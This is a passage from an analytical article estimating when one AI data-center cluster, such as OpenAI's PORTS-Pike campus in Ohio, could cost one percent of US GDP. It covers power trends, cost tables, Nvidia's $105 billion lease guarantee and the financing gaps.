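According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The two Colossus sites fit that pace, with a doubling time of just under ten months between Colossus 1's 278 MW in February 2025 and Colossus 2's 1,246 MW in late November 2026.

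From 1,246 MW, the time needed to reach 8.7 GW is

10 months × log2(8.7 / 1.246) = 28 months

which leads to March 2029. GDP growth raises the target in the meantime and adds nearly two months. The next table starts from that result and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Date when a cluster reaches 1% of GDP |
|---|---|
| $38 billion per GW, ten-month doubling, GDP growth of 5% | May 2029 |
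| Price of $48 billion per GW | February 2029 |
| Colossus 2 has 1.4 times the estimated power | December 2028 |
| Colossus 2 has the estimated power divided by 1.4 | October 2029 |
| Doubling every eight months | November 2028 |
| Doubling every twelve months | December 2029 |
| All of the faster assumptions together | April 2028 |
| All of the slower assumptions together | June 2030 |

The factor of 1.4 is Epoch AI's usual margin of error. The eight and twelve months are arbitrary, but they show that the date depends about as much on the growth rate as on the size of today's largest site.

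Epoch AI also measures the record by computing capacity, which has doubled every seven months. A cluster's price follows its power much more closely than its computing capacity, so it would be a mistake to use that doubling rate, which would bring the date forward to the summer of 2028.

The bigger doubt is whether the ten-month trend can continue at all. It covers less than two and a half years and depends on a handful of sites. To stay on the trend, a company starting on empty land today would have to build 8.7 GW in 28 months, or about 3.7 GW a year. That is more than five times the pace at Colossus 2, where SpaceXAI, which builds faster than its competitors, needed 21 months for the first 1.25 GW.

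### What companies are building

The planned sites on Epoch AI's list match the trend for only a few more months. The middle column shows which site would hold the record at each date if every listed project opened on schedule.

| Date | Largest site on the list | Ten-month trend |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Colossus 2, 1,531 MW | 1,530 MW |
| March 2028 | New Carlisle, 1,925 MW | 3,780 MW |
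| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin, 2,263 MW | 4,340 MW |

By May 2028, the largest site would have about half the power the trend predicts. The record would take almost 21 months to double rather than ten. If that pace continued, a cluster would reach one percent of GDP in June 2032 at Epoch AI's price, or in October 2031 at $48 billion per gigawatt.

The list is bound to undercount sites that open a few years from now, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only when construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Epoch AI also says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so builders may not have started on a site that will open in late 2028. The undercount doesn't explain the gap in May 2028 as easily, because that is only 18 months away and most sites opening then would have to be under construction by now.

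Colossus 2 could close part of the gap. If SpaceXAI finishes all the buildings that Musk has listed, the site will have about 2.7 GW. The trend reaches that size in November 2027, so SpaceXAI could finish almost a year late and still match the trend. Delays at Fairwater would widen the gap. A few hundred megawatts at an existing site matter little for the later dates, which require a campus several times larger than any on the list.

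### The PORTS-Pike campus

Such a campus is planned for Piketon, in southern Ohio, at and around the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where the federal government enriched uranium during the Cold War. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data centers. OpenAI will rent them under a 20-year lease, and Nvidia will supply the chips.

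Officials and company representatives broke ground on 20 March 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). The project then had a developer and a power plan, but no tenant. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) describes the agreements of 17 August, which added OpenAI's lease and Nvidia's support.

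The developer calls the campus 10 GW, and the Department of Energy (2026) says that 10 GW of new generation will power 10 GW of data centers. OpenAI's lease is for about 8 GW of IT power. The two numbers probably describe the same buildings, since 10 GW of facility power for 8 GW of IT power is an overhead ratio of 1.25, well within the normal range. But local reporters write that OpenAI is leasing "most" of the campus, which would leave about 2 GW for someone else. If the 10 GW were all IT power, the campus would cost $380 billion at Epoch AI's price, or 1.15% of GDP.

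Pike County (2026), in a term sheet dated 18 November, gives the best description of SB Energy's plan, which is to build up to 17 data center buildings in phases, with OpenAI as the tenant. That works out to 471 MW of IT power per building, 4.6 times as much as a building at Abilene. At Epoch AI's price, each would cost about $18 billion, more than half the cost of the whole Abilene campus.

Nvidia (2026) stated in its quarterly report of 26 August that it supports 4.25 GW of IT power in nine phases, an average of 472 MW per phase. Given the number of buildings, each phase is very likely one building. If so, Nvidia supports nine of the 17 buildings and has an option on the other eight.

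The first 800 MW should be available in 2028. In Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Jensen Huang expects the companies to put the buildings Nvidia supports into service between 2028 and 2030. OpenAI describes a six-year construction programme ending in 2032. A federal energy official speaking in Cincinnati was slightly more optimistic. According to WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*, he said the campus would grow to about 8 GW over the next five years, which would be by 2031.

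### What the campus would cost

Press reports put the campus's cost at $500 billion, which is also the announced budget for the entire Stargate programme. The table compares this figure with estimates based on the campus's size.

| Basis | Calculation | Cost | Share of today's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's price | 8 GW × $38 billion | $304 billion | 0.92% |
| Vera Rubin site | 8 GW × $48 billion | $384 billion | 1.16% |
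| Bernstein's current price for Vera Rubin | 10 GW of facility power × $39.5 billion | $395 billion | 1.19% |
| Bernstein's June price | 10 GW of facility power × $47 billion | $470 billion | 1.42% |
| Nvidia's expected sales, plus buildings | 8 GW × $53–65 billion | $423–517 billion | 1.28–1.56% |
| Press reports | – | $500 billion | 1.51% |

At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, PORTS-Pike would cost slightly less than one percent of US GDP even if it opened today. It would exceed one percent if a gigawatt cost more than $41 billion, which is likely because the companies will fill the campus with chips at least as new as Vera Rubin.

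The fifth row is based on Huang's post, in which he expects each generation of Nvidia systems in the first 4.25 GW to include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring Nvidia $150–200 billion in revenue. That is $35–47 billion per gigawatt for the hardware alone, well above Epoch AI's $26 billion and the $30 billion implied by Bernstein's current price for a Vera Rubin rack. Adding Cushman & Wakefield's average of $17.6 billion per gigawatt for the buildings gives the $53–65 billion in the table.

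Huang was explaining to investors why the deal would pay off, so he had a reason to choose a high number. The low end is still believable because it comes to $100,000 per GPU, close to the $104,000 implied by Bernstein's current rack price. Huang also expects OpenAI's commitments of 12–16 GW to mean roughly $600 billion of Nvidia computing through 2030, or $37.5–50 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the same range.

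The $500 billion figure therefore makes sense if the future chips cost about as much as Huang hopes. It could also include the power plants, or more than one generation of chips. For the campus the companies describe, with one set of chips and no power plants, $380–500 billion is more realistic than Epoch AI's $304 billion.

### Gas plants and transmission lines

SoftBank and SB Energy plan at least 10 GW of new generation, including 9.2 GW from natural gas. Japan is to fund the gas plants with $33.3 billion under its 2025 trade and investment agreement with the United States. That is 0.10% of US GDP and works out to about $3,600 per kilowatt, much more than the $2,500 that Goldman Sachs assumes for new capacity. SB Energy has promised to pay another $4.2 billion for high-voltage lines and substations, which it is developing with AEP Ohio, the local utility.

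Adding both sums raises Epoch AI's $304 billion to $342 billion, or 1.03% of GDP. The campus would then pass 1% even at the lowest price per gigawatt. But counting the whole $37.5 billion would overstate the campus's cost, because SB Energy has also promised to make spare generation and transmission capacity available to other customers.

Power affects the timetable more than the cost. The first 800 MW can rely mostly on the existing grid. The rest needs new plants and lines, and the gas programme is starting well below its headline capacity. *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing* (O'Connell) reports that Ohio's siting board will hold a public hearing on 10 December on a 1.77 GW plant, which it has not yet approved. SB Energy's partners have proposed a second project of up to 5 GW, which could bring the total to about 6.8 GW.

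The existing grid and the first plant could together supply about 2.6 GW if the plant needs no reserve. That is enough for 2.1 GW of IT power at the campus's overhead ratio. A cluster of that size would be one of the largest in the world, but at the Vera Rubin price it would cost about $100 billion, or 0.3% of GDP.

The 1.77 GW plant should start operating in stages from the third quarter of 2028 if construction begins in early 2027. AEP Ohio still needs the siting board's approval for a roughly 50-mile, 765-kilovolt line, a voltage utilities normally use to move power between regions.

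### What Nvidia's $105 billion covers

Nvidia has promised to pay up to $105 billion, or 0.32% of US GDP, if OpenAI fails to meet certain obligations at PORTS-Pike. This is a residual-value guarantee, not a construction budget. Meta gave its partners a similar guarantee at Hyperion, but Nvidia is guaranteeing another company's lease.

Banks and investors have to fund the buildings years before OpenAI pays rent on them. They would normally want a tenant with a strong credit rating, which OpenAI does not have. The guarantee lets them rely on Nvidia instead. The form that Nvidia attached to its quarterly report sets out the steps:

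1. SB Energy finishes a building and the lease starts. Only then does the guarantee for that building take effect.
2. OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, and does not fix the problem in time.
3. SB Energy has the right to end the lease and intends to use it. It notifies Nvidia, which has a set period to check the claim.
4. Nvidia chooses what happens next. It can take over the lease, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, have it sell the property, or let the lease end. It can also postpone the decision for up to a year if it pays certain costs in the meantime.
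5. If the building brings in less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays the difference, up to the cap.

Suppose Nvidia divided the $105 billion equally among the nine phases, so that each had a guaranteed value of $11.7 billion. If OpenAI defaulted on one building and SB Energy found a tenant whose lease was worth $8 billion, Nvidia would pay the remaining $3.7 billion. It would pay the whole $105 billion only if OpenAI defaulted soon after all nine buildings had opened and nobody else wanted any of them. The real values for each phase are not public, because Nvidia left that schedule out of the filing.

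Nvidia could then try to recover the money from OpenAI. Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) quotes an earlier filing in which OpenAI agrees to reimburse Nvidia for everything it pays. That promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

Nvidia expects its exposure to fall as OpenAI pays rent over the 20 years. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI reaches a satisfactory credit rating, but Nvidia redacted the required rating.

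The cost of the cluster should exclude the $105 billion for three reasons. First, Nvidia pays nothing if OpenAI pays its rent. Second, the payment for lost value applies only to finished buildings, so it cannot fund their construction. The form also defines a termination payment for the period before a building is ready, but Nvidia redacted the amount. Third, SB Energy recovers its construction costs through the guaranteed rent, so adding the rent to those costs would count the same buildings twice.

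The cap is still useful evidence about those costs. According to the form, the guaranteed value consists of costs related to the data center, power and transmission. At Cushman & Wakefield's average, buildings for 4.25 GW would cost $75 billion. A proportional share of the gas plants and power lines would add $20 billion. The total of $95 billion is close enough to the $105 billion cap to suggest that the companies based the cap on what the infrastructure would cost, perhaps with interest or a reserve added.

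Nvidia originally considered a guarantee of about $250 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the reduction may reflect a smaller project rather than better terms, since a guarantee for the full 8 GW at the same $24.7 billion per gigawatt would be $198 billion. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share price fell 5% after news of the larger guarantee.

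Critics call the arrangement circular because Nvidia is supporting a customer that will use the building to hold Nvidia's chips. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* reports Huang's answer that OpenAI will pay the lease. He also argues that Nvidia could find another tenant, since many companies use its chips. Both points hold in normal times. In a slump, the guarantee would have the same weakness as Meta's at Hyperion, and Nvidia's own sales would be falling. At the end of July, Nvidia had $57 billion in cash and marketable debt securities, about half of what it could owe. It had earned $60 billion in the previous three months, so it could probably pay unless its profits collapsed too.

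In return, the site must use Nvidia's systems for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. If one generation of chips for the 4.25 GW brings in $150–200 billion, this commitment could be worth much more to Nvidia than the expected cost of the guarantee.

### What nobody has paid for yet

Nvidia's actual investment is $1.5 billion for a stake in SB Energy. OpenAI and SoftBank invested another $1 billion in January. Together, these investments equal less than 1% of even the lowest cost estimate for the campus.

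| Part of the project | Cost | Share of today's GDP | State of the financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine buildings that Nvidia supports | About $75 billion | 0.23% | Guarantee signed, construction loans still to come |
| Eight more buildings | About $66 billion | 0.20% | Nvidia may extend its support but does not have to |
| First set of chips, servers and network | $208–376 billion | 0.63–1.14% | Talks reported |
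| Gas plants | $33.3 billion | 0.10% | Japanese funding announced |
| Transmission | $4.2 billion | 0.01% | SB Energy has agreed to pay |

The chips are by far the largest gap. Lilly reports that Nvidia and OpenAI were discussing how to finance up to $350 billion of chip purchases over the life of the project. At most of the prices above, that would buy one set of chips for all 17 buildings, but OpenAI would need about four sets over 20 years. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reported in August that the financing structure was not yet defined.

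Lenders might be willing to finance a campus this large. CNA reports that Nvidia formed partnerships with six financial institutions in August to raise over $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. One campus could use up most of that, although the money is meant for many customers. In a study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI also concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing capacity. But it found in June that the five largest builders were on course to spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in. They can borrow the difference, but OpenAI would then be competing with them for the same lenders.

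The money must ultimately come from OpenAI's customers. StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus* says that OpenAI will pay the rent from revenue, cash flow and new capital. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion per gigawatt per year, the finished campus would need to bring in about $68 billion a year, or 0.2% of today's US GDP, to cover its costs.

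Even the buildings are not certain. SB Energy plans to finance them one at a time or in small groups. Under the county's term sheet, it would make $100 million payments when it closes the construction financing for the first, third and fifth buildings. The term sheet is also not binding. Pike County's commissioners approved it the day it was finished (Salley 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). Six days later, the county's lawyer told residents at a crowded meeting, "Nothing has been decided" (Tackett 2026, *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet*).

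The local payments in the term sheet would hardly affect the cost of the campus. SB Energy would pay up to about $4 billion over the years, about 1% of the campus's price, and each building would be fully exempt from property tax for 15 years.

Land and permits could matter more. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reports that SB Energy's permit applications place data centers on a little over 1,000 acres of private land around the old plant. The company had options to buy the land in August and planned to start construction in October. Data Center Frontier reports that Ohio's environmental regulator had earlier found one of the company's applications incomplete and asked for more information about wetlands and endangered species. OpenAI says the later phases depend on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing.

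### When the campus could reach one percent

The table below shows how the campus grows if everything goes to plan. It assumes that all 4.25 GW of the first commitment are running at the end of 2030 and the full 8 GW at the end of 2032. Costs are shown as a share of each year's GDP, assuming 5% growth.

| End of | IT power | Cost at $38 billion per GW | Cost at $48 billion per GW | Share of that year's GDP |
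|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.8 GW | $30 billion | $38 billion | 0.08–0.11% |
| 2030 | 4.25 GW | $162 billion | $204 billion | 0.40–0.51% |
| 2032 | 8.0 GW | $304 billion | $384 billion | 0.69–0.87% |

At either price, PORTS-Pike would never cost one percent of GDP. To reach one percent at the end of 2032, it would need to cost at least $443 billion, or $55 billion per gigawatt. At the reported $500 billion, it would pass one percent around the middle of that year and reach 1.13% by the end. Whether it becomes the first cluster to cost one percent of GDP therefore depends mostly on Nvidia's prices in 2030 and 2031.

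Hyperion and Colossus 2 both have room to grow, and either one, or a new campus announced next year, could reach one percent of GDP before PORTS-Pike. But PORTS-Pike has a tenant, a chip supplier, a guarantor and federal land, and its developer still allows six years for 8 GW. That is good evidence against the trend's date of May 2029, by which time the campus may have two or three buildings. A date in the early 2030s fits both this schedule and the slower pace of Epoch AI's construction list. Companies may also prefer to link several sites of 1–2 GW, in which case it's possible that no cluster will reach one percent.

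The cost in any single year would stay far below one percent of GDP. Over six years of construction, $304–500 billion averages $51–83 billion a year, an annual build share of **0.15–0.25%** of today's GDP. Even in the busiest years, with almost 2 GW of new capacity at the highest price, spending would be under 0.3% of that year's GDP. Epoch AI estimates that all US investment in data centers, computing hardware and networks came to 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Average annual spending on PORTS-Pike would be a ninth to a sixth of that share.

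Even a company that built a cluster on the ten-month trend, and spent $365 billion on it over two years, would spend only about 0.5% of GDP a year. A four-month training run on that cluster would cost much less than one percent of GDP, because it would use up only about a fifteenth of the cluster's price.

### Earlier forecasts

In early 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) projected that the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 GW and have hardware worth $200 billion. That is close to one percent of US GDP, though the paper doesn't mention that mark. According to Epoch AI, power and hardware cost had both been doubling every year, and the projection continued those trends. Five yearly doublings from Colossus 1's 278 MW in February 2025 give 8.9 GW in February 2030.

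The forecast of $200 billion excludes the buildings. Adding Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt for everything except hardware, or $108 billion for 9 GW, would bring the total to $308 billion. That is 0.93% of today's GDP and 0.77% of GDP at the end of 2030. The hardware would probably cost more than $200 billion, since 9 GW at today's $26–30 billion per gigawatt comes to $234–270 billion.

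The forecast of one doubling a year could be too low for 2026 and too high for 2030. It puts the largest site at about 940 MW now, and Colossus 2 has a third more. By 2030 the largest site would have to reach 9 GW, but PORTS-Pike is due to have less than half of that in 2030.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast a much more expensive cluster, costing over $1 trillion, or 3% of today's US GDP, around 2030. For 2026 he forecast a cluster of about 1 GW costing tens of billions of dollars, which Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have matched.

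His trillion-dollar cluster would use about 100 GW. That implies $10 billion per gigawatt, about a quarter of Epoch AI's price, at which 100 GW would cost $3.8 trillion, or 11% of GDP. The dollar figure is less extreme than the power, since a trillion dollars buys about 26 GW at Epoch AI's price. Clusters would reach that size in the summer of 2030 if the ten-month trend continued. A 26 GW cluster would be more than three times the size of PORTS-Pike, so to finish it by then, a company would have to start within the next two years and build several times faster than SB Energy plans to in Ohio.
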